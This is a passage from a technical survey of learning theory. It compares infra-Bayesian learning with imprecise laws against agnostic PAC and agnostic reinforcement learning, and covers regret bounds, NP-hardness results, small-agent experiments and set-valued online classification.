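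Suppose the learner currently estimates that action a leads to the outcome distribution M̄(a). A law M is hard to distinguish from this estimate if M̄(a) lies in or near the credal set M(a) for the actions that the learner takes. The relevant distance is measured only from the estimate to the set. It is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the set, however large the set is, because an environment that obeys M could behave exactly as estimated.

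Let D be this distance, in a standard measure called Hellinger distance, and let r̄(a) be the expected reward of a under the estimate. The learner chooses a distribution p over actions, and the opponent chooses weights μ on the laws that add up to at most 1. The robust coefficient for the estimate M̄ is

dec(ε) = min over p, max over μ of E[V(M) − r̄(a)], subject to E[D²] ≤ ε²,

and the coefficient of the class is its largest value over all estimates. In words, it is the reward per round that a learner may have to forgo, relative to the maximin value, while its observations fail to expose the error. (Weights below 1 let the opponent use a law that is somewhat too easy to detect, but count its loss only in part.)

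The learner also needs good estimates to turn the coefficient into an algorithm. Appel and Kosoy obtain them from a simulated prediction market. Each law has a bettor who wagers against the market's odds when those odds fall outside the law's credal sets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever the outcome. A bettor for a true law would profit steadily if the odds kept violating that law, but no bettor's wealth can exceed the total, so the violations have to remain small. For 1,000 laws, with probability 99%, the squared errors add up to at most ln(200,000), or about 12, over any number of rounds fixed in advance.

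An additional bettor guards against a problem that ordinary bandits do not have. Suppose a true law says that a lever's expected reward is at least 0.7, its actual reward is 0.8, and the estimate stays at 0.9 forever. The estimate is consistent with the law but always too high. The additional bettor profits when rewards are overestimated, which drives the estimates down.

Apart from estimation errors, regret is at most about 2T · dec(ε), with ε of order 1/√T. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows like √T, and if it shrinks like √ε, regret grows like T^(3/4). The lower bounds are weaker. They guarantee only that regret is at least of order √T in the second case, and they do not apply in the first. Together, the upper and lower bounds still determine when a class is learnable, meaning that some learner has regret of order T^q for some q below 1. The class is not learnable if dec(ε)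 shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. It is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimation errors are small enough.

The coefficient also leads to the earlier rate for the machine that shows only its total payment. Suppose the estimate is a constant payment of 1 − η. However the learner spreads its settings over the sphere, the cap around some law receives a share of them no larger than order η^(d/2). Outside that cap the estimate is consistent with the law, so the error goes unnoticed as long as η^(d/2) is below ε², up to a constant. The unnoticed loss can therefore be of order ε^(4/d), which is T^(−2/d) per round when ε is near 1/√T. The definition of learnability is generous enough to include this class for any fixed d, even at this rate.

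### Environments with states

So far each action has had an immediate outcome, but Appel and Kosoy also treat reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state of the environment. Their model is a *robust Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a robust one, they determine only a credal set, and the adversary picks a distribution from it at every step. Each round is now a whole episode.

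For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, the new regret bound is of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound was of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3), though one factor of H there comes from a different assumption about the size of the rewards. The exponent of T has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2, but the dependence on the number of states is much worse, so the result matters mainly as evidence that regret of order √T is possible. Ignoring that extra factor of H, constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 6.4 billion episodes for 20 states and 5 actions, and about 4,400 for 3 states and 2 actions.

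The class in this theorem includes inequalities, and the proof uses them. It replaces each law with a weaker one that recommends one action in each state and gives only a lower bound on a single expected quantity, the reward plus a value attached to the next state. The theorem is consistent with the example on the sphere because here the numbers of states and actions are finite, so the learner can return to the same combination repeatedly, and the bound grows with S and A.

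Appel and Kosoy also improved the bound for linear classes, so that it grows in proportion to D_Z instead of D_Z². These results concern how much data a learner needs, but their algorithm may take an impractical amount of computation. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in the case with states.

### The cost of computing

Kosoy and Pathak found a class of laws that a learner can handle with reasonable amounts of data and computation. The actions x and the outcomes y each form a ball, and the reward is linear. A law consists of linear equations that connect x with the expected outcome, again with a lower limit on the angle S. A polynomial-time learner achieves regret of order √T for this class, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do much better, because the class contains ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the best possible rate.

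The method gradually learns which outcomes are possible. It joins the action x and the expected outcome y into one vector w = (1, x, y). The true law confines these vectors to a subspace, which the learner tries to identify. Without noise, it could begin with nothing and add a new direction whenever an outcome did not fit the directions it already had. With noise, it cannot be certain of any single direction, so it keeps an ellipsoid that starts small and grows. The learner treats outcomes inside the ellipsoid as possible and chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best. The ellipsoid begins too small and omits many bad outcomes, so the learner's estimates are optimistic. If the adversary never uses some directions, the learner never discovers them, but this does not harm its performance.

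In a simple version, the learner repeats each action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements is logarithmic in n. If the average falls inside, the learner has earned at least the maximin value, minus about 1/√n per round. The total regret over T rounds is of order n + T/√n, up to logarithms. Setting n = T^(2/3), which for a million rounds means 100 blocks of 10,000, gives regret of order T^(2/3), again up to logarithms.

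Fixed-length blocks waste rounds, since the learner can recognise a very bad action long before round 10,000. The better version drops the sharp boundary and penalises each outcome according to its distance from what the learner has seen. It recomputes the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the accumulated penalty reaches a threshold. Bad actions then get shorter blocks than good ones, which reduces the regret to √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model to which they had given their notes.

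Choosing an action requires maximising a minimum, which is often intractable. Here a duality argument converts the inner minimum into a maximum. Because the resulting non-convex quadratic problem has only a small, fixed number of constraints, an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve it in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

This depends delicately on the two balls. Kosoy and Pathak prove that learning becomes NP-hard after any one of these changes:

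- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The actions form a general polytope, such as a cube.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations may depend on the action.

For example, suppose an action assigns a number x_i between −1 and 1 to each point i of a network, so that the set of actions is a cube. Under some laws, the guaranteed reward rises with the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all links. This sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every x_i is 1 or −1. A corner divides the points into two groups, and each link between the groups adds 4 to the sum. The best action therefore gives the division with the most links between the groups. Finding that division is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. In a triangle, the best division has two of the three links between the groups, so the sum is 8.

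In this example the difficulty arises even for someone who already knows the law. Learning can't be easier than finding a good action for a known law, because anyone who knows the law can simulate the adversary, let the learner play against it, and infer a good action from what the learner does. Learning can be harder, however, as Kosoy and Pathak show by constructing a class in which finding the best action for a known law is easy but learning is computationally hard.

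The simplex is the most troubling of the three cases because probabilities over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so it is probably the first case that anyone applying the theory would try. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case over a whole family of problems, and many particular laws in the family may be easy.

### Experiments with small agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built and tested agents of this general kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent can mix hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian does, or combine them without weights and act on the worst one. To check the code, they gave the agent only weighted hypotheses and compared it with a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. The two agents behaved identically.

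In another test the chance of winning changed in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of winning. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the better arm in the actual environment, a stricter benchmark than the maximin value. The agent's regret is at most 0.3 per round, while an agent committed to the first arm can have a regret of 0.5. The comparison is not very demanding, because the Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on single corners of the permitted region. Aryal and colleagues point out that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

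Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money into a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. The closed box could hold $10 and the open one held $1, so taking only the closed box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent switched its choice at that accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

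In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm was also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents assigned it either 99% or 1%. The table gives the results for agents that always took the action they currently rated highest.

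| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In dangerous worlds, the cautious agent thus did as well as a Bayesian agent with a correct prior and much better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. If so, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10q to an agent that gives probability q to a risky world, and the other arm is worth 0.3. Any Bayesian agent with q above 4% would therefore have avoided the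 better arm once it had identified which arm that was. The agent with a 1% prior did badly because 1% is below that threshold, and a much vaguer prior would have been safe.

Such small tests can show that the update rule runs correctly and how much regret caution causes in a given world. They provide little evidence about the regret bounds, because the agent was built differently from the learners in the theorems. Those learners are pessimistic about what happens within a law but optimistic about which law is true. At some point they would act on the stricter law that the world is safe, and they would drop it only if the evidence went against it. The agent in the trap experiment took the worst case over safe and risky worlds together. In a typical safe run its regret was 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100, so the agent could not find out that the better arm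 was harmless. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' regret is still linear in the number of rounds. A more optimistic learner would not have done well in 100 rounds either, since it takes about 300 pulls to have a 95% chance of seeing an event whose probability is 1%.

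## Agnostic learning and its benchmark

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that any hypothesis is true and measures the learner against the best member of a class. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) chose the name because the designer of such an algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. They built on David Haussler's decision-theoretic framework and added a *touchstone class*, the set of functions used as the benchmark. The learner may choose its answer from a richer class, but the answer must do nearly as well as the best function in the touchstone class.

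### What the definition still assumes

In classification, an unknown distribution D produces pairs of an input x and a label y. The error L(h) of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh pair from D. An algorithm agnostically PAC learns a class H ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") if, for all positive ε and δ, there is a sample size m such that for every D, m independent examples from D lead it to a classifier ĥ with

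L(ĥ) ≤ min { L(h) : h in H } + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The realizable version makes the same demand only for distributions under which some member of H has zero error.

The definition allows any relation between inputs and labels, including none. But the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and the inputs on which ĥ is judged must come from that same distribution. Kearns and colleagues deliberately kept the independence assumption. If a spam filter learns from last year's mail and spammers then rewrite their messages to get past it, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the learner assumed nothing about what makes a message spam. By contrast, an environment that satisfies an imprecise law may react to the learner in every round.

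The guarantee is also weak when no classifier in H is accurate. If the best one has an error of 0.45, the learner may have an error of 0.5, the same as guessing at random between two labels.

### The price in examples

Suppose H contains 1,000 classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05. In the realizable case, a single mistake rules out a classifier. About 200 examples are enough to bring the earlier error bound for a classifier that fits them all down to 0.05.

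In the agnostic case every classifier may make mistakes, so the learner has to estimate error rates. It picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample. This goes wrong only if some classifier looks better than it is by more than ε/2, or the best one looks worse than it is by more than ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits each of these 1,001 events to a probability of e^(−mε²/2). Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, accordingly gives the sample size

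m = (2/ε²) · ln((|H| + 1)/δ),

which is about 7,900 here. A common variant that controls errors of estimation in both directions gives about 8,500. Either way the agnostic learner needs some 40 times as many examples, and the ratio grows as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.01 the figures are about 990 and 198,000.

No better proof could close this gap in general. Telling a classifier with an error of 0.30 from one with an error of 0.35 is like telling apart two coins whose biases differ by ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. For infinite classes, log |H| is replaced by the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner's error after m examples is d/m in the realizable case, and its excess error over the best classifier is √(d/m) in the agnostic case. Lower bounds match both rates. With d = 10 and 10,000 examples,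 the rates are 0.001 and about 0.03.

### Why the same classes are learnable

Although the sample sizes differ, they are finite for exactly the same classes of binary classifiers, those with a finite VC dimension. The classical proof is indirect. It shows that both kinds of learnability are equivalent to *uniform convergence*, which means that a large enough sample estimates the error of every classifier in the class at once. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, found a direct route that turns any realizable learner into an agnostic one:

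1. Draw some inputs without labels and, separately, some labelled examples.
2. For every way in which some member of H would label the unlabelled inputs, run the realizable learner on the inputs with those labels. Keep all the resulting classifiers.
3. Return the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

This works because one of the runs in step 2 uses the labels that h°, the best classifier in H, would give. The data in that run are realizable even if nature's labels often differ from those of h°, since step 2 ignores nature's labels. The learner therefore probably returns a classifier that differs from h° on at most a share ε/2 of the inputs, so its error exceeds the best by at most ε/2. Step 3 then only has to choose from a finite list. In the example with 1,000 classifiers, step 2 needs about 424 unlabelled inputs and at most 1,000 runs.

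The argument does not use uniform convergence, so it also covers cases where uniform convergence fails. In an example by Benedek and Itai, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the class contains the classifier that always answers 1 and every classifier that answers 1 only on some finite set. In the realizable case, a learner needs only one example. It answers 1 everywhere if the label is 1, and 0 everywhere otherwise. Uniform convergence still fails, because when the truth is 1 everywhere, the classifier that answers 1 on exactly the sampled inputs fits the data perfectly but is wrong on every other input.

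The equivalence applies only to the number of examples needed, not to computation time. A class of VC dimension 10 can label 1,000 inputs in up to about 2.7 × 10²³ ways, and step 2 runs the learner once for each labelling. No general reduction can be fast unless P = NP. Halfspaces, which separate inputs by a flat surface, are easy to learn when one of them labels every input correctly, but when none does, finding a nearly optimal one is NP-hard. Kearns and colleagues found evidence of the same difficulty for simple conjunctions such as "x₁ and not x₃". This difficulty doesn't by itself favour partial realizability, because learning with imprecise laws also becomes NP-hard after small changes to the few classes known to be tractable.

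The equivalence has exceptions even when we consider only the number of examples needed. If labels can be arbitrary real numbers, digits far past the decimal point in each label can encode which hypothesis produced it. A single noiseless example then identifies the hypothesis, but even tiny noise destroys the code. The equivalence can also fail when the task is to learn a distribution instead of a classifier.

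### When a choice decides what the learner sees

A labelled example tests all 1,000 classifiers at once, since the learner can check what each of them would have answered. Pulling a lever tests only that lever. Bandit theorists usually measure an agnostic learner by its *regret against the best action in hindsight*,

max over a of Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t),

where r_t(a) is what action a would have paid in round t and a_t is the action the learner took. With K actions and T rounds, the best achievable bound is of order √(KT), even if an opponent chooses the rewards.

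For 10 levers and 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 316, or 0.03 per round. For a million levers it is 100,000, but regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. The learner can try at most one lever in a hundred. If it saw the reward of every lever after each round, a standard algorithm would keep its regret below √(T ln(K)/2), which is about 263. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the missing observations. Kosoy and Pathak call the situation hopeless for large finite classes, and there are impossibility results for infinite classes.

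Regret in hindsight can also miss the effects of a different course of action. Suppose the left lever always pays 0.5, and the right lever pays 1 if the learner also pulled it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A learner that always pulls the left lever has no regret, because the right lever would have paid nothing in each round. Yet always pulling the right lever would have earned about twice as much. The maximin benchmark has the same problem, since every true law must allow the right lever to pay 0. In both frameworks, the remedy is to treat a whole episode as one round and a complete plan as one action, but this makes the number of actions enormous.

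### Agnostic reinforcement learning

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether reinforcement learning can have a theory of agnostic learning as complete as the one for classification, and names two obstacles. The learner has to explore to get informative data, and it has to account for its own later errors when it evaluates an early action.

The hypotheses here are usually *policies*, rules that assign an action to each state. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, ask for a policy whose expected reward per episode is within ε of the best in a class Π, whether or not Π contains an optimal policy. In the worst case this takes a number of episodes of order

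min { A^H, |Π|, SA } / ε²,

where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and S the number of states. With two actions, 30 steps, a million policies and a vast number of states, the smallest term is |Π|. For ε = 0.1 the learner needs on the order of 100 million episodes. In classification, a million hypotheses enter the sample size only through their logarithm, which is about 14.

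The reason is that an environment can be a branching tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end and only one end gives a reward. With A actions and H steps, this is a bandit problem with A^H arms. A learner can try to share data between policies by acting at random and judging each policy on the episodes that happened to follow it. But with two actions and 30 steps, only about one episode in a billion follows any given policy. Classification is much easier because it has a single step, so with two actions half the episodes follow any given policy.

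The bound does not hold for every large class. Jia and colleagues define the *spanning capacity* of Π as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in one state and action 0 everywhere else. There is one such policy for every state, perhaps billions, but no episode contains action 1 more than once. At step 30 the policies can reach at most 31 different pairs, while an unrestricted class could reach about a billion. This class can be learned with a number of episodes that grows only polynomially in H.

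If the learner has a simulator that it can query at any state and action, a small spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for learning. If it can only play episodes from the start, this is no longer sufficient. Jia and colleagues construct a class with small spanning capacity for which the number of episodes needed still grows faster than any polynomial.

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) studies forms of access between these two. A learner that can return to any state it has already seen may need exponentially many episodes, even in environments that are easy to cover and even if Π contains an optimal policy. A learner that can start episodes from an exploratory distribution, which covers the relevant states well, may also need exponentially many. If the learner can do both, agnostic learning is feasible in environments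 with a few hidden states that each produce many different observations, as when a robot moves between a few rooms but never receives the same camera image twice. This result also requires the exploratory distribution to meet a stronger coverage condition.

That left open how much it helps to know that Π contains an optimal policy when an exploratory distribution is available. Li (2026) settled the question in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, with results obtained through GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. If the distribution covers only the states that policies visit, the number of episodes needed can still be exponential in H. Under a stricter coverage condition, which requires the distribution to cover the possible next states after every action, the number is exponential in √H.

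The algorithm behind the better rate works backwards through an episode of H steps in blocks of L steps. Within a block it chooses among the A actions at random, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by A^L. At each boundary between blocks, the error from later blocks can grow by a factor C that measures the quality of the coverage. Longer blocks therefore require more episodes, but shorter blocks give the error more chances to grow, since there are H/L blocks. Setting L = √H balances the two effects. The result is still far from practical, because for 100 steps, two actions and C = 8, the bound contains a factor of about 10²⁴.

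The proof needs an optimal policy in the class because an optimal policy is at least as good as the learner's continuation from every state. The learner's shortfall is then never negative, so a small average shortfall under the exploratory distribution also limits the average under other distributions. The best policy in an agnostic class may be better than the learner's continuation in some states and worse in others, and these differences can cancel in the average under one distribution but not under another. Under the same stricter condition, the agnostic problem remains exponential in H, so the close link between realizable and agnostic learning in classification does not carry over.

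These results don't show that partial realizability succeeds wherever agnostic reinforcement learning fails. The lower bound contains the term SA, so with 20 states and 5 actions the agnostic learner needs only on the order of 100/ε² episodes. The hard cases have very many states, and Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for robust Markov decision processes also grows with the number of states. The advantage of their bound is in environments that vary within the limits of a law, where regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length.

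### Paying for the distance to the truth

A compromise is to keep an ordinary hypothesis class and add an error term for its distance from the environment. The bounds have the form

regret ≤ R(T) + c · ε · T,

where R(T) is the regret in the realizable case and ε is the distance. In the simplest case, a hypothesis predicts the mean reward of every lever to within ε. If a is the lever it ranks first and b is the best lever, then a pays at least its prediction minus ε, b pays at most its prediction plus ε, and the prediction for a is at least as high. So a is worse than b by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.02 this is up to 0.04 per round, or 400 over 10,000 rounds, and more data will not reduce it.

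Such a loss may be acceptable, but ε has to bound the error on every lever, or in reinforcement learning over the whole state space. Appel and Kosoy object that realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. Suppose a hypothesis is exact for 999 levers and predicts 0.9 for the last one, which pays nothing. Its average error is 0.0009, but its largest error is 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the other levers pay at most 0.8, a learner that trusts this hypothesis will pull the bad lever, because choosing the highest prediction favours overestimates. By contrast, a classifier that is wrong on one input in a thousand errs only that often, because its answers do not affect which inputs arrive.

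An imprecise law can describe this machine truthfully by specifying the 999 means and leaving the last lever unconstrained. The law's maximin value is the best mean among the 999. Each such law leaves one particular lever unconstrained, so a designer who does not know where the approximation fails needs a class with a law for each lever where it might fail.

### One reward curve under three assumptions

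Kosoy illustrates the difference with a bandit that has one lever for each number x from 0 to 1. Suppose first that the reward of lever x is exactly a polynomial in x of degree at most 2. Three pulls then determine the curve. If levers 0, 0.5 and 1 give rewards of 0.41, 0.86 and 0.81, the curve is 0.41 + 1.4x − x², which peaks at x = 0.7 with a reward of 0.9. The learner pulls that lever from then on, so its total regret is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.62, however long the game lasts.

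If we drop the assumption about the curve but still compare the learner with the best lever, the learner can fail completely. Suppose every lever pays 0.3 except one at a random position, which pays 1. A million pulls will almost surely all return 0.3 and provide no useful information about where the good lever is. The regret is 0.7 per round forever, and no algorithm can do better.

In the partially realizable version, each hypothesis only sets a lower bound f(x) on the reward, where f is a polynomial of degree at most 2 with values between 0 and 1. The rewards may be jagged and change from round to round, as long as they never fall below a true bound. As with equations, the learner is optimistic. It picks a lower bound with the highest peak among those that no observation has contradicted, and pulls the lever at that peak. Kosoy expected this to converge quickly for low degrees but did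 not derive a rate.

For degree 2, the total regret is at most 7 in a game of any length. Let V be the highest peak of any true lower bound, and call a round a mistake if it yields less than V − ε. That true bound is never eliminated, so the bound the learner acts on always has a peak of at least V. After a mistake at x, every remaining bound lies below V − ε at x. But a parabola that stays between 0 and 1 and peaks inside the interval falls by at most 4s² at a distance s from its peak, so any later peak inside the interval must be more than √ε/2 away from x. For ε = 0.01 this distance is 0.05, which leaves room for at most 20 mistakes between the endpoints. Each endpoint can add one more, for a maximum of 22. In general there are fewer than 2/√ε + 3 mistakes, and integrating this over ε from 0 to 1 gives the regret bound of 7.

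If the highest true lower bound is the earlier curve with its peak of 0.9, the learner earns at least 8,993 in 10,000 rounds, even if a hidden lever pays 1. If every lever but one pays 0.3, the highest true lower bound is the flat line at 0.3, and the learner has to earn only 0.3 per round. The problem has become learnable partly because the benchmark is lower and partly because there are few dimensions. At this spacing, few points fit on a line, whereas many millions fit on the sphere of settings for the machine with eleven dials.

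### Which guarantee implies the other

The lower benchmark can be much too low. Take ten levers, and let the first pay with probability 0.9 in five rounds out of six and with probability 0.3 in the remaining one. It averages 0.8. The other nine always pay with probability 0.3. Every true law must allow for the first lever's bad rounds, so none can promise more than 0.3. A learner that always pulls the second lever earns about 3,000 in 10,000 rounds and has no regret against any true law, but its regret against the best lever in hindsight is about 5,000. An ordinary bandit algorithm would earn roughly 7,700, if we take √(KT) as its regret. (If the bad rounds come at regular intervals, treating six pulls as one round allows a law to state the average. If they come irregularly, six of them may fall together.)

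Low regret against true laws therefore does not imply low regret in hindsight. The converse holds if both benchmarks use the same actions. As with lower bounds on a few levers, the best action in hindsight earns, in expectation, at least the maximin value V(M) of any true law M per round. A learner whose expected regret in hindsight is at most R therefore earns at least T · V(M) − R in expectation.

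This argument does not need a class of laws. With ten levers and many rounds, a standard bandit algorithm does nearly as well as the strongest true law of its environment, even if nobody has written that law down. Partial realizability adds little in this setting. If every law is exact and one of them is true, the maximin value is the mean reward of the best lever, so the two benchmarks are equal.

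With a million levers, a continuum of them, or long episodes, the stronger guarantee is often unattainable, so the implication is of no use to the learner. An agnostic learner can restore its guarantee by competing only with a short list of actions or policies, but then the implication fails. If the list for the machine with eleven dials contains ten settings with rewards of at most 0.5, a learner can match the best of them and still earn 0.5 less per round than it would by following the true law, because the setting needed to follow that law is not on the list.

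## Set-valued labels, where both assumptions meet on one problem

Bandits make it hard to compare learning with a true law and learning without one, because the two theories usually use different classes and benchmarks. Classification allows a closer comparison. Let each hypothesis h assign to every input x a set h(x) of allowed labels instead of a single label. We can then study the same class when one of its members is the true rule and when none is.

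A hypothesis of this kind is a simple imprecise law, whose credal set for the input x contains every distribution over the labels in h(x). *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting how a car will move. Physics and the car's design limit how fast it can accelerate, but one would rather not rely on assumptions about the driver. Another example is the syntax of a programming language. If a Python file begins with "2=", the next symbol must be "=". Many symbols can follow "2==", but "#" cannot.

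### Predicting a set of labels

In Kosoy's setting the learner also predicts a set. In each round it receives an input x, predicts a set of labels α, and then sees one label y. If h\* is the true hypothesis, y always lies in h\*(x), and the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x).

The learner makes an *overconfidence mistake* if α leaves out the label that occurs, and an *underconfidence mistake* if α includes a label that h\* rules out. It can detect every overconfidence mistake, but not underconfidence mistakes, because it doesn't know h\*(x). Always predicting the full set of labels avoids overconfidence but is underconfident whenever h\*(x) excludes any label. Requiring α to equal h\*(x) would be too strict, since the adversary may never show some of the allowed labels.

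In ordinary online learning, each hypothesis allows one label per input. The learner can predict by majority vote among the hypotheses that still fit the data. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with n hypotheses the learner makes at most log₂ n mistakes, which means at most 9 when n = 1,000.

With sets of labels the cost can be n − 1. Let the inputs be the numbers from 1 to n and the labels 0 and 1. The hypothesis h_k allows only the label 1 on input k and allows both labels on every other input. The adversary starts with input 1. Whenever the learner predicts {0, 1}, the adversary shows the label 1 and repeats the input. When the learner predicts {1}, the adversary shows 0 and moves on to the next input. (The other possible predictions, {0} and the empty set, are mistakes as soon as a 1 appears.)

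After m moves the learner has made m overconfidence mistakes and faces input m + 1. If it predicts {0, 1} there n − 1 − m times in a row, the adversary can declare h_{m+1} true. This hypothesis fits all the data and makes each of those predictions an underconfidence mistake, bringing the total to n − 1 mistakes. A learner that always stops predicting {0, 1} before then reaches the last input with n − 1 overconfidence mistakes. With 1,000 hypotheses the adversary forces 999 mistakes in fewer than a million rounds. Randomising the predictions can at best halve the expected number of mistakes.

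No class of n hypotheses forces the learner to make more mistakes than that. The learner can predict exactly the labels that all the remaining hypotheses allow. This prediction is never underconfident, and each overconfidence mistake eliminates at least one hypothesis.

In a shorter game, the learner does better by waiting before it rules out a label. Let N be the number of rounds. The learner predicts {0, 1} on each input until it has seen the label 1 there √N times. It then switches to {1}, and if a 0 ever appears on that input, it returns to {0, 1} for good. Underconfidence mistakes can occur only on the one input that the true hypothesis restricts, and there are at most √N of them. Each input causes at most one overconfidence mistake, after at least √N rounds on that input, so there are at most √N of these too. In 10,000 rounds the learner makes at most 200 mistakes, even if the class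 contains a hypothesis h_k for every natural number k. Kosoy's lower bound for this infinite class is 100.

Up to logarithmic factors, these are two of only three possible growth rates when the set of labels is finite. In the published version, Kosoy (2026) uses two numbers to state which rate applies. The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension* AL is the number of mistakes an adversary can force in a game of unlimited length. The ordinary *Littlestone dimension* L is the number of mistakes the adversary could force if the learner had to predict h\*(x) exactly but saw the whole set after each round.

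- If both are finite, the number of mistakes stays bounded.
- If AL is infinite and L is finite, it grows like √N.
- If both are infinite, it grows like N.

The infinite class above has L = 1, because a learner that saw the whole set could predict {0, 1} on every new input, remember the answers, and be wrong only once. Ordinary online learning has no middle rate. Here the middle rate comes from the missing feedback. Kosoy shows that it also occurs in apple tasting, an older problem in which a sorter finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. Predicting {1} corresponds to tasting, since the next label can refute it. If the learner predicts {0, 1}, the adversary can answer with an uninformative 1 forever.

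All these results assume that some hypothesis is true. Kosoy leaves open the case where none is, and reports that the classical methods do not seem to work there. It is not obvious how to define a mistake in that case, because the condition α ⊆ h\*(x) refers to a true hypothesis.

### Hypotheses that are undefined on some inputs

*A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, by Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, answers the agnostic question for one special case. It covers *partial concepts*, which are classifiers that assign each input the label 0, the label 1 or "?" for undefined. If a partial concept is true, the inputs on which it is undefined never occur, so in Kosoy's notation h(x) is the empty set for these inputs. Leaving x undefined is therefore a strong assumption about the data, whereas h(x) = {0, 1} places no restriction on the label of x.

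Such claims can make learning much easier. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and a flat gap of width at least 0.2 separates the inputs with label 0 from those with label 1. A partial concept can express this by being undefined inside the gap. The class of all such concepts has a VC dimension of order 100, whatever the dimension of the space. For ordinary halfspaces, which have no gap, the VC dimension grows with the dimension of the space.

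For the agnostic case, Alon and colleagues count every "?" as an error and prove that the same partial classes are learnable whether or not a member of the class is true, both from independent examples and online. The online regret over T rounds is at most of order √(LT), up to a logarithmic factor. The same equivalence holds in ordinary classification, but the usual method there, choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample, can fail for partial classes. For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs and each hypothesis assigns 0 to half of them and "?" to the rest. Always answering 0 then makes no errors, but a learner that has to return a member of the class must work out which 500 inputs can occur, which takes hundreds of examples.

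The convention also makes the agnostic guarantee weak for rules that cover only part of the data. In the earlier sequence, where every even bit repeats the one before it, a partial concept defined only on the even bits counts as wrong in half of all rounds, even though it is right wherever it applies. A learner can match that error rate by tossing a coin. If the hypothesis instead allows both labels on the odd bits, it is a true law in Kosoy's sense, and a learner with few mistakes must predict almost all the even bits correctly.

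### One valid answer is enough

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) gives the learner an easier task. In round t, the learner receives an input x_t and predicts one label, which is correct if it belongs to a set S_t of valid labels. One motivation is language generation, where a prompt has many acceptable continuations but the training data typically contain only one. The agnostic question is now well defined because S_t exists whether or not any hypothesis describes it.

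Pour and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback that the learner may get after its answer:

- *Mistake-unknown*: it sees one valid label, which the adversary chose before the learner answered.
- *Mistake-known*: it sees one valid label and whether its own answer was valid.
- *Set-valued*: it sees the whole set S_t.

In the realizable case, some h\* in the class satisfies h\*(x_t) = S_t in every round. A class of n hypotheses then costs at most log₂ n mistakes, even if the learner never finds out which of its answers were wrong. The algorithm, which Pour and colleagues take from Joshi and colleagues, gives every hypothesis a weight of 1 at the start and works as follows:

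1. Answer with the label ŷ whose supporters, the hypotheses that allow it, have the largest total weight.
2. After seeing the valid label y, discard every hypothesis that excludes y.
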